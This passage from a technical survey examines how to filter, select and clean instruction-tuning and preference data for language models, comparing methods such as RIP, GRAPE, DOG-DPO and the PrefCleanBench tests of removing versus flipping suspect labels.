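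The researchers also tried filtering by each RIP measure alone, using ArmoRM to score the trained models' answers to 470 validation prompts. Training on the unfiltered data gave a score of 0.1831, and training on the data filtered by RIP gave 0.1898. The best scores from filtering by a single measure were 0.1880 for the rejected response's reward, 0.1859 for its length, 0.1854 for the reward gap and only 0.1841 for the chosen response's reward. Filtering by the rejected response's reward alone achieved about 73 percent of RIP's improvement.

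The gap measure adds little to the other two. Filtering on reward and length alone already gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 57.1 and scores within a point of RIP's on the other benchmarks. The first hypothesis therefore has much stronger support than the second. RIP's success also depends mainly on one part of the example, the rejected response, which falls short of judging the whole example together.

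Three further experiments changed the data, the source of the scores or the size of the model. Each cell below gives the score without filtering, then the score with it.

| Experiment | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, human scores, 8B model | 5,081 of 10,161 | 25.2 → 34.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 37.1 → 39.5 |
| WildChat, LLM judge's scores, 8B model | 5,999 of 16,837 | 40.1 → 44.3 | 41.1 → 42.5 | 42.5 → 43.9 |
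| WildChat, ArmoRM scores, 70B model | 17,725 of 40,000 | 54.3 → 67.7 | 70.5 → 82.9 | 55.3 → 58.8 |

RIP's gains on HelpSteer2 are large and exceed those from a prompt judge that kept about as many examples and reached 27.8 on AlpacaEval 2. But the best version of RIP on this dataset used only one cutoff, removing pairs whose rejected response was shorter than 1,303. The experiment shows that length can be a useful filter on human-rated data, but it doesn't test a combination of signals.

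Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gained 13.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.4 on Arena-Hard. Yu and colleagues reused the cutoffs from the smaller model instead of computing new medians. These cutoffs kept 44 percent of the prompts, compared with 23 percent for the smaller model. A stronger model probably gives fewer bad answers, but the larger model also wrote only 32 responses per prompt, which makes a very bad one less likely to appear.

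### What RIP removes

To test whether the filter finds bad prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct rate WildChat prompts from 1 (useful for training) to 5 (harmful to training). They counted a prompt as low-quality if both models rated it 4 or 5. They also had both models answer each prompt three times, and counted the prompt as unsafe if either model refused even once on safety grounds.

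| Filter | Low-quality prompts left | Unsafe prompts left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 12.27% |
| Reward gap only | 17.7% | 8.07% |
| Rejected length only | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| Rejected reward only | 10.4% | 0.04% |
| All three (RIP) | 8.9% | 0.00% |

The first version of the paper reported a fall from 31.59 percent to zero, with GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge. Yu and colleagues replaced those figures in the revision.

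Every measure lowers the share of bad prompts, which supports both hypotheses. If these rates hold for all 20,000 prompts, the unfiltered set has about 4,580 low-quality prompts and the filtered set about 400. RIP then removed about 91 percent of the low-quality prompts but also 73 percent of the others, so the judges would have found nearly three-quarters of the discarded prompts acceptable.

One explanation is that these prompts have faults that appear only when a model tries to answer them, which is the assumption behind joint cleaning. Another is that RIP finds pairs with a better rejected response, and the prompts themselves matter little. Yu and colleagues tested the second explanation by keeping every prompt and choosing a less extreme rejected response, from the bottom quarter of the scores instead of the very bottom. The validation score barely changed, from 0.1830 to 0.1842, and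 the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed at 48.2. Better pairing alone therefore can't explain RIP's gain on that benchmark, although it did raise the WildBench score to 44.5, most of the way to RIP's 45.6.

An extension called Self-RIP provides stronger evidence. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote 20,000 new prompts, each time working from eight examples drawn from the prompts RIP had kept. Training on the new prompts with DPO gave a score of 53.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 49.1 when the examples came from unfiltered WildChat. The new prompts had new responses, so the gain must have come from something in the kept prompts that the model could imitate. That could be clarity, or just a tendency to call for the kind of long answer that scores well. Filtering the new prompts with RIP as well raised the score to 60.2.

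### Objections to RIP

RIP may reject good prompts because they are hard or specialized. A difficult programming question can produce some excellent answers and some useless ones, giving it a large reward gap and a low rejected score. RIP discarded the request "alignment in excel vb.net", for example, because of its large gap. Yu and colleagues concede that prompts with large gaps are not necessarily low-quality, and suggest that such questions often lack the details needed for a consistent answer.

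The benchmark results show no overall loss in these subjects. On WildBench, filtering raised the coding score from 37.1 to 41.4 and the score for mathematics and data analysis from 32.2 to 36.6. The 0-to-5 prompt judge did about as well, with 40.9 and 37.1, while keeping three and a half times as many prompts. These broad scores could still hide losses on rare topics.

RIP also depends on the reward model. ArmoRM picks the chosen and rejected responses, supplies two of the three measures and scores the validation answers used to choose the cutoffs, so its biases affect every stage. The best evidence that RIP doesn't rely entirely on ArmoRM is an experiment in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct supplied the scores as an LLM judge. RIP still helped, but the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 9.4 points to 4.2.

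Length is harder to defend as a sign of quality. One group of 646 prompts clearly asked for a very short reply to a chat message. About 90 percent of the rejected responses were short and low-scoring, so RIP removed most of the group, even though the users had asked for short replies. The length cutoff also removes nearly every unsafe prompt, because refusals are usually brief. That may help a model meant for general conversation, but it would empty a dataset such as PKU-SafeRLHF, which is meant to teach models how to handle harmful requests.

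Yu and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results count against the related worry that RIP only trains models to write more. Filtering slightly shortened the average answer, from 2,134 to 2,048 characters, and the main score adjusts for length. This doesn't fully answer the worry for HelpSteer2, where length was the only criterion and answers grew from 1,733 to 1,941 characters.

Finally, RIP can reject a prompt when the fault is the model's. It discarded most of a group of 466 prompts, largely requests for comic stories about fictional characters, and the researchers attribute the poor responses to Llama's tendency to avoid writing such stories in detail. A model without that tendency might have produced good training pairs from the same requests. If RIP mainly filtered out prompts that one model handles badly, its selections should be of little use for another model.

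Yu and colleagues checked this by using the 8-billion-parameter model's responses to filter prompts for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored 64.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 54.3 without filtering and 67.7 when its own responses were used to filter. The corresponding Arena-Hard scores were 76.7, 70.5 and 82.9. Filtering with the smaller model's responses therefore produced about three-quarters of the full gain on AlpacaEval 2 and half on Arena-Hard. This suggests that much of what RIP detects is common to both models, while the rest depends on which model wrote the responses. However, the two models come from the same family and may share weaknesses.

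RIP has not worked everywhere. When Lee and colleagues applied it to prompts from UltraFeedback, they got a length-adjusted win rate of 8.6 percent, compared with 11.9 percent without a filter. One likely reason is that UltraFeedback has fewer bad prompts to remove, since an LLM judge used by Djuhera and colleagues rated more than 75 percent of its prompts good or excellent. A median cut discards half the prompts regardless of their quality.

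## The view that no example has a fixed quality

RIP's results depended on the dataset and on the model that wrote the responses, as sceptics of filtering would expect. They hold that how much an example helps depends on the model and on the rest of the dataset, so a curator can't determine its quality from the prompt, responses and label alone. In support, they argue that filters often fail to beat random selection.

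### Filters against random selection

Two studies from October 2024 found that training on the examples filters rate highest often doesn't beat training on a random sample of the same size. It should if filters measure quality.

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six methods that need no stronger outside model, including the IFD ratio. Each method picked 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a mostly synthetic collection of about a million, and another 10,000 from 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B on each selection and on five random draws.

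With OpenHermes, the random draws gave Qwen average benchmark scores between 57.0 and 59.3. The IFD ratio gave 55.1, and the best method gave 59.6. A one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, showed no significant advantage over random selection in any of 24 comparisons, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92.

However, that test could hardly have detected a difference. It compared scores across benchmarks, and a single model could score 33 on one benchmark and 82 on another, which hides a gain of one or two points. With WildChat, ZIP, a method that favors data that compresses poorly, had a higher average than all five random draws on both models, yet its p-values were 0.31 and 0.36. The study is good evidence that the gains were small, but not that there were none.

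*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested more than 60 configurations with one base model, LLaMA-7B. It used four source datasets, selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and repeated random selection with three seeds. It reported error bars but no significance test. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA, which combines quality scores with a rule against picking similar examples, consistently beat random selection. Rankings also changed with the number of examples selected. On Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 human-written examples, the IFD method did best at 5,000 examples and worst at 10,000. Selection could also cost more than it saved, since running IFD on the Alpaca dataset cost about $111, while training on all of Alpaca cost about $16.

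In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of selecting from a larger pool. For each of seven benchmarks, they selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, then 10,000 from the full pool of 5.8 million, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each set. The table shows average scores.

| Selection method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
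|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD ratio | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity to target, NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity to target, GTR-base | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity to target, RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Six of the eight methods did worse when selecting from the larger pool, though the drop for ordinary random selection was negligible. A filter that recognized good examples should have improved, because the larger pool contains more of them. One likely reason for the decline is that 10,000 examples are the top 5 percent of the small pool but only the top 0.17 percent of the large one. If a score is only loosely related to quality, the very highest-scoring examples include many that score high for the wrong reason, such as garbled text with high perplexity.

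RDS+, the most successful method, rates each example by its similarity to sample queries from the target task, which the curator supplies. The model about to be trained turns each query and each candidate into a vector by averaging its internal activations, with more weight on later tokens. The method then cycles through the queries, adding the most similar remaining candidate for each, until it has enough examples. The same example can therefore rank high for a mathematics benchmark and low for a chat benchmark, which supports the sceptics' view.

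RDS+ also uses information that random selection lacks, because its queries resemble the test questions. Ivison and colleagues checked this by selecting a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven benchmarks. RDS+ averaged 50.9 with queries from the benchmarks and 50.4 with queries from Arena-Hard, which was not among the seven, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection. On a second pool, built from the sources of Tülu 3, RDS+ scored 76.1 with benchmark queries and balanced random selection scored 74.7, but RDS+ with Arena-Hard queries scored only 67.3. The advantage depends on a good choice of target. The researchers ran each method other than random selection only once, so small differences may be noise.

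*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) also supports this view. In instruction tuning, selecting training data to suit a set of target examples worked better than selecting it at random, but only slightly better when the target examples and the candidate pool came from the same source.

For preference data, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection of pairs in online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training and a judge labels them. The active method aimed to select the most informative pairs. It first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the widest gap in the reward implied by the DPO formula. The tests covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

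Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate over random selection and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. It did help the weakest setup, Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data. There, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The standard deviations of 14 to 16 points suggest that random selection ruined some runs and left others intact. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so another might do better.

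People who filter data reply that these experiments don't test cleaning. Suppose 5 percent of a pool of 200,000 examples are defective. Cleaning would remove those 10,000 and keep the other 190,000. The experiments on instruction data instead kept 10,000 and discarded 190,000, nearly all of which were sound. A random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 500 defective examples and would preserve the pool's variety. A fair test of cleaning would remove the 10,000 examples that a filter flags and compare the result with that of removing 10,000 at random.

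Many of the losing scores also weren't designed to find defects. Perplexity and the IFD ratio measure how hard a response is to predict, and the active method in online DPO is designed to select informative pairs. We can infer little from their failure about a filter that checks whether an answer is true.

Diddee and Ippolito's results partly support this reply. They also sampled at random from the examples that none of their filters had selected, and in most tests the models trained on these samples performed worst. The rejected examples therefore seem to have been worse on average, even though no filter reliably picked the best ones. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), models trained on random subsets of Alpaca always performed worse than those trained on the full dataset, while training on subsets chosen by the paper's own score improved performance.

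The sceptics can answer that the pool's quality seems to matter less than this reply implies. Xia and colleagues considered WildChat noisier than OpenHermes, yet models trained on random draws from WildChat scored slightly better on average, at 59.2 against 58.1 for Qwen and 53.4 against 53.0 for Llama. They suspected length was the reason, since WildChat's conversations averaged 1,142 tokens and the OpenHermes examples 354. When they selected long examples from a range of topics, Llama did better than with any random draw from either pool, but Qwen didn't.

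### Value for one model but not another

An example that teaches one model something may only repeat what another already knows. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that a model gained in pretraining, and the risk may be greater if the responses are unlike anything the model would write. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, therefore propose choosing responses separately for each model. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to a prompt and selects

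$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}(x)} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of candidate responses and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. If one correct solution uses fractions and another uses decimals, two models may find different ones more probable, and each would train on its own favorite. GRAPE compares only responses to the same prompt. It never drops a prompt for being too easy or too hard, as a perplexity filter might.

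The controlled experiment used about 80,800 prompts on coding, mathematics and logic. Several models generated additional responses, and the researchers kept those with valid answers. They compared GRAPE with training only on responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the strongest of these models, and with training on three times as many randomly chosen responses. The scores are averages over coding and mathematics benchmarks.

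| Model trained | Strongest model's responses | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE scored higher in every comparison, by up to 13.8 points over the strongest model's responses and up to 17.3 over the larger dataset. Ranking responses by the strength of the model that wrote them would have given all four models worse training data.

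In a second experiment, GRAPE selected one existing response for each of 350,400 prompts from the training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 after training on this selection, compared with 32.8 after training on a randomly chosen response to each prompt and 33.2 after training on all 1.58 million available examples. Mistral and Qwen also did best with GRAPE. Because the random version used the same prompts and the same number of examples, the 3.1-point gain over it must come from the choice of responses.

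These results show that a response's probability under the base model is a useful signal, but they don't show that the best response differs much from model to model. A response that one model finds probable may simply be clear and conventional, which would help any model. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train each model on the responses selected for another. RIP offers a rough comparison for prompts, since selections made with one Llama model were still partly useful for another.

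Training data that closely fits a model can still produce worse results. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on solutions written by fine-tuned copies of the same models, which should fit very closely. Mistral's average score fell from 32.7 with the original dataset to 28.4, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 36.8 to 29.4. The researchers attribute the decline to less varied solutions.

People who filter data can accept that an example's usefulness depends on the model and still remove false answers, which are false for every model. If a base model assigns the highest probability to 85°C as the boiling point of water on Everest, GRAPE will select that answer from a set that also includes the correct one. The controlled experiment largely avoided this problem by checking answers before GRAPE chose among them. In the second experiment, the responses came from curated instruction data or were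 the chosen responses in preference pairs. GRAPE's success is therefore evidence for matching responses to a model after a quality check, not for skipping the check.

### Value that depends on the other examples

Suppose a curator can keep two of three examples. Two are accurate, nearly identical explanations of how vaccines work, and a judge rates each 9 out of 10. The third converts miles to kilometers and is rated 7. Selecting by rating keeps both explanations. But suppose the first explanation raises a model's benchmark score by 0.9 points, and adding the second raises it by only 0.1 more, while adding the conversion instead would raise it by 0.7. Keeping both explanations then raises the score by 1.0 point, while keeping the first explanation and the conversion raises it by 1.6.

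Either explanation adds 0.9 points without the other and 0.1 points with it, although its text is the same in both cases. Removing both loses a full point, but removing only one loses 0.1, which might wrongly suggest that both are useless.

Deduplication handles the simplest cases. Coverage extends the idea to examples that differ in wording but teach similar things. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measure it by grouping a dataset into clusters of similar examples. If $P$ gives each cluster's share of the full dataset and $Q$ its share of the selection, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

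$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_j P(j) \log \frac{P(j)}{M(j)}$. The divergence is zero if the selection keeps the original proportions. If a dataset has two equal clusters and the selection comes entirely from one of them, it is about 0.22.

The researchers tested five scores that favor difficult examples, on three multiple-choice datasets and two models. Random selection often did as well or better, and it always had the lowest divergence. Across methods and selection sizes, lower divergence went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Low divergence seems to explain why random selection did well, but part of the correlation comes from selection size. The selections ranged from 1 to 75 percent of the data, and a larger selection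 will usually both resemble the full dataset more closely and train a better model.

Selecting for coverage directly is a better test. Pandia and colleagues grouped the data into one cluster for each example they wanted, then drew an example at random from each cluster. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from the more varied Tülu 3 mixture, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. With 5 percent of the data, it scored 62.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for the full sample. On a coding test at the same size, however, it scored 31.8, compared with 36.5 for random selection. Coverage seems to help most when the pool is too varied for a small random sample to represent well.

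Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, instead score an example by how much it helps the model with other examples. Their measure, weighted in-context influence, takes four steps:

1. Find the candidate's nearest neighbors in the dataset and divide them into clusters.
2. Take the most complex example from each cluster as a probe.
3. Put the candidate in the model's prompt as a demonstration, and record how much the IFD ratio of each probe falls.
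4. Average the reductions, giving more weight to probes that are less similar to the candidate.

For a candidate $a$ with the set of probes $\mathcal{B}$, the score is

$$\text{wICI}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{1 - \cos(a, b)}{2}\,\big[\text{IFD}(b) - \text{IFD}(b \mid a)\big]$$

where $\cos(a,b)$ is the similarity of the two prompts. Suppose the ratio falls by 0.2 on a probe with a similarity of 0.8 and by 0.1 on a probe with a similarity of 0.4. The weights are 0.1 and 0.3, so the contributions are 0.02 and 0.03. The smaller improvement counts more because it reached a less similar prompt. The curator then goes down the ranking and skips any candidate too similar to one already selected.

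Difficult examples were not especially good demonstrations. The top tenth by difficulty and the top tenth by unweighted influence shared 10.1 percent of their examples on one dataset and 14.4 percent on another, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

Han and Huang trained two models on the top 10 percent of each dataset and had an LLM judge compare them with models trained on all the data. The models trained on the selected data did better in all four cases, with wins exceeding losses by 17 to 31 percent of the test prompts. The advantage over ordinary IFD selection was at most 1.7 percentage points, and IFD selection did better in one case. Without the rule against similar examples, influence selection did worse than IFD in all four, so much of the method's success came from controlling redundancy. In a separate test on medical questions, the method outperformed a random 30 percent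 of the data in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to nearly 20 points.

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, apply the idea of coverage to preference pairs. They represent each pair by subtracting the model's internal vector for the rejected response from its vector for the chosen one. The difference describes the direction in which the pair should move the model. The method then looks for strong pairs with different directions. For two pairs of strengths $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $K$, it prefers a large value of

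$$\det \begin{pmatrix} q_1^2 & q_1 q_2 K \\ q_1 q_2 K & q_2^2 \end{pmatrix} = q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - K^2)$$

Two duplicates have a similarity of 1, so the determinant is zero however good they are. At a similarity of 0.1, the determinant is 99 percent of its maximum. For larger selections, the method adds one pair at a time, favoring the pair that increases the determinant most.

The pool combined five safety datasets and contained 259,000 pairs. DOG-DPO kept 30,000 of them, or 11.6 percent. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted, followed by a utility score averaged over tests of truthfulness and toxic language.

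| Training pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 at random | 81.1 / 54.1 | 69.2 / 43.5 |
| 30,000 by LLM ratings (DEITA) | 82.9 / 54.6 | 67.7 / 43.5 |
| 30,000 by reward model | 96.0 / 55.9 | 71.7 / 46.0 |
| 30,000 by DOG-DPO | 96.6 / 57.6 | 77.3 / 47.1 |
| All 259,000 | 97.7 / 60.3 | 74.4 / 45.9 |

DOG-DPO clearly beat random selection, and on Gemma it also beat training on all the pairs. On Llama, training on the full dataset did best, and the model trained on pairs chosen by the reward-model filter resisted nearly as many attacks. In a separate comparison, selecting only the strongest pairs, without regard to redundancy, gave the worst protection. "Strength" here means the size of a pair's signal in the model's vectors, so that result isn't evidence against ratings from a judge. DOG-DPO has been tested mainly on safety data, where the two responses usually differ sharply.

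*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can become harmful when clean examples surround them.

Those who filter reply that redundancy and defects are separate problems. A second copy of a good explanation is unnecessary, but a false explanation is wrong even if it is the only one on its subject. Selecting for coverage doesn't remove such errors. If a tenth of the examples in every cluster are defective, then drawing one from each cluster will leave about a tenth of the selection defective. This method may also favor odd examples, since a small cluster of garbled text gets as many places as a large cluster of ordinary questions.

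The other two methods have similar weaknesses. Weighted in-context influence tests whether a candidate makes the dataset's existing responses easier to predict, so a candidate can score well if it shares an error with many of its neighbors. DOG-DPO squares the components of each direction before comparing pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses only reverses the signs of these components, so the features shared across datasets stay the same and the method can hardly distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

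A curator could therefore remove defects and then select for coverage. The sceptics' point still matters in the first step, because a strict filter can remove nearly everything on a subject, as RIP did with requests for short chat replies. An imperfect example may be worth repairing if it is the only one of its kind, even though a curator might safely drop it from a dataset with a hundred like it.

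## Does a suspect label mean a wrong label?

A curator has to know what is wrong with an example before repairing it. When reward models or an LLM judge disagree with a pair's label, the simplest explanation is that the annotator marked the wrong response, and the simplest repair is to flip the label. Comparing flipping with removal tests this explanation. If the suspect pairs only had swapped labels, flipping would correct them all while removal would discard them, so flipping should help at least as much. If removal does better, some of the suspect pairs must have a different fault or no fault at all.

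### What the comparison can show

The result also depends on how often the detector is right. Suppose a correctly ordered pair does a model $g$ units of good, a wrongly ordered pair does $h$ units of harm, and a share $q$ of the suspect labels is wrong. Removing a pair has no effect either way. The average effects of keeping or flipping it are

$$\text{keep: } (1-q)\,g - q\,h \qquad\qquad \text{flip: } q\,g - (1-q)\,h$$

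Let $q$ be the share of suspect labels that are wrong, $g$ the good a right pair does, and $h$ the harm a wrong pair does. Keeping the suspect pairs is better than removing them when $q$ is below $g/(g+h)$, and flipping their labels is better than removing them when $q$ is above $h/(g+h)$. If $g$ and $h$ are equal, both thresholds are one half and removal is never the best choice. If $h$ is larger than $g$, removal is best between the two thresholds. In the earlier DPO example, a wrong label had a gradient weight of 0.62 and a right label 0.38. If harm and good are in that same proportion, removal is best when between 38 and 62 percent of the suspect labels are wrong.

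If removal works better, that is evidence against the claim that nearly all suspect labels are wrong. It doesn't prove that the prompts or responses are bad, because the detector may have flagged many correct labels.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

The broadest comparison is PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's benchmark. It includes five ways of finding suspect pairs, each with one version that removes the pairs and another that flips their labels. The five are GPT-4o as a judge, the reward gap, a majority vote of six public reward models, a unanimous vote of the same six, and the difference between the IFD ratios of the two responses. Three more methods only remove pairs. Two use InsTag's complexity and diversity measures, and the third uses the IFD ratio of the chosen response.

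Yeh and Li applied all 13 methods to Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO, and measured the results in two ways. The average reward is the score that a reward model outside the committee gives the trained model's answers. The win-tie rate is how often the trained model won or tied when GPT-4o compared its answers to 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

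The table shows average rewards for the majority vote.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Removal | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 7.287 | 7.010 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.253 | 4.028 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 8.478 | 3.179 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.834 | 5.458 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Flipping the labels on the same pairs helped only on Anthropic-HH, and it halved the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF.

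The other detectors mostly followed the same pattern. Across the five detectors and four datasets, removal gave a higher reward than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal beat leaving the data uncleaned in 13 cases, while flipping did so in only 3.

Flipping did better than removal in four cases. With the unanimous vote, it scored 6.842 against 6.278 on Anthropic-HH and 5.371 against 5.211 on HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, it scored 4.114 against 3.889 with the reward gap and 4.065 against 3.992 with the IFD difference. The Anthropic-HH result is the most informative, because a label that all six models contradict is more likely to be wrong than one that only four contradict. On HelpSteer2, both flipping and removal did worse than leaving the data unchanged.

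The choice of scorer doesn't explain removal's lead. Yeh and Li scored the answers again with two other reward models, and removal won 15 of 20 comparisons with each. Public reward models may share biases, so a scorer may give higher scores to models trained to agree with the committee. That should help flipping more than removal, because flipping trains the model toward the committee's choice on every suspect pair, while removal only stops training against it.

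The SFT stage offers a partial explanation, because a mistaken flip there also taught the model to imitate the worse response.

### What the flagged pairs looked like

To find out why flipping failed, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept prompts tended to give a clear instruction or ask a specific question. Many of the flagged prompts were bare greetings, vague questions, or requests such as writing product descriptions without any product data. Models usually answered these with generic or invented text, and ranking one such answer above another isn't much use. Some of the flagged pairs had correct labels, so flipping them introduced errors.

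This supports the joint view that a suspect label can result from a bad prompt. However, Yeh and Li don't count how many flagged pairs had bad prompts or correct labels, and 50 pairs would give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if half had bad prompts. They also inspected only HelpSteer2. Flipping labels did the most damage on PKU-SafeRLHF, where language models wrote the prompts to cover categories of harm, so empty greetings are an unlikely cause there.

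Yeh and Li also conclude that several judges are better than one. They read 50 Anthropic-HH pairs that only GPT-4o had flagged and 50 that only the committee's majority vote had flagged, and found that the responses in most of these pairs were similar in quality. They argue that when both responses are harmful, GPT-4o has to pick one and agrees with the label about half the time, so many such pairs stay in the dataset. The committee tends to split its votes, which they say makes removal more likely.

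The last step doesn't fit their own rule, which removes a pair only if at least four of the six models vote against its label, so a pair with a three-three split stays. If each model voted at random, the committee would remove about 34 percent of such pairs, while a single random judge would remove 50 percent.

The committee's better results must have another cause, perhaps more accurate votes where the responses really differ. The number of judges can't fully explain the results either, because removal by unanimous vote used the same six models and did worse than removal by GPT-4o on three of the four datasets. A fairer test would compare the committee with each of its members alone.

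### Weaknesses in the measurements

The win-tie rate makes cleaning look better than it is because it counts ties in the new model's favor. If two models are equally good and tie on 30 percent of prompts, each wins 35 percent, and the win-tie rate is 0.65. A value above 0.5 shows only that the new model lost fewer than half the comparisons. In the main results, 45 of 52 win-tie rates were above 0.5, but the average reward rose in only 22 of the 52. Flipping by majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF had a win-tie rate of 0.55 even though the reward had halved. With 200 prompts, a rate of 0.65 has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points.

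The removal rates are another problem. Yeh and Li tried treating 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of pairs as suspect with the reward-gap and IFD methods. The table shows average rewards when they removed pairs by reward gap.

| Dataset | No cleaning | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | 6.333 | 6.057 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
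| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 5.998 | 6.482 | 5.884 | 5.870 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | 6.544 |

Yeh and Li put the best removal rate between 20 and 30 percent, close to earlier estimates of the share of wrong labels in Anthropic-HH. The rewards only weakly support that range. They ran the same test with the IFD difference. Across the eight combinations of method and dataset, the highest reward came at 10 percent in four, at 20 or 30 percent in three, and at 40 percent in one. On UltraFeedback, removing pairs by reward gap hurt at every rate.

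For these methods, the main results report the best of the four rates, chosen after seeing the outcomes. Picking the best of four noisy results overstates the benefit of both removing and flipping, and can change which one scores higher. For the IFD difference on UltraFeedback, the main results use the 40 percent rate, which had the highest win-tie rate. Removing 10 percent gave a reward of 4.165, which would have beaten flipping's 4.065 and left three exceptions instead of four. The committee votes have no rate to tune, so this problem doesn't affect them.

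The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to explain. The majority vote removes every pair that the unanimous vote removes, plus others. Yet removing the smaller set cut the reward from 6.318 to 3.273, while removing the larger set raised it to 8.478. If the benefit came from removing bad pairs, removing the worst of them should not have been so harmful. Flipping scored similarly low, at 3.201 by unanimous vote and 3.179 by majority vote, so these three runs may share a training failure that has little to do with the labels. Without PKU-SafeRLHF, removal still wins 11 of the remaining 15 comparisons, but the most dramatic evidence against flipping is gone.

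Yeh and Li report no error bars, and they did not train a model on data with the same number of pairs removed at random. The InsTag results show why that control matters. Both InsTag methods ignored the labels and kept only 6,000 prompts, less than 4 percent of the Anthropic-HH training set, yet they raised the reward on that dataset from 6.001 to 6.720 and 6.770. Complex or varied prompts may be better for training, but training on less data might also raise the reward in this setup. Removing pairs would then have an advantage over flipping their labels that is unrelated to data quality.

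### Other models and training methods

Removal by majority vote transferred well to other training methods. Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven alternatives to DPO, and the average reward rose in 26 of 28 cases. The larger of the two drops was on HelpSteer2 with CPO, a relative of DPO that does not use a reference model. Removal lowered the reward there from 6.920 to 4.305, yet the win-tie rate of 0.705 favored removal. Yeh and Li don't explain this conflict. The other drop was on PKU-SafeRLHF with KTO.

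One of the seven alternatives was robust DPO, which corrects for labels that flip at random. Without cleaning, it had a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, including 4.240 against 6.001 on Anthropic-HH. Removal raised its reward on all four. If random flips were the main fault in these datasets, a well-tuned robust loss should have done at least as well as the ordinary one. This is only weak evidence against the random-flip model, because Yeh and Li may have assumed the wrong flip rate.

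The benefit of removal depended more on the dataset than on the base model. With four other base models of up to 7 billion parameters, removal raised the reward every time on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many harmful prompts, so they probably contain more pairs in which both responses are harmful, which flipping the label cannot fix.

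Yeh and Li tested only removal methods on the other models and algorithms, so their evidence against flipping comes from one base model trained with DPO.

### When flipping works

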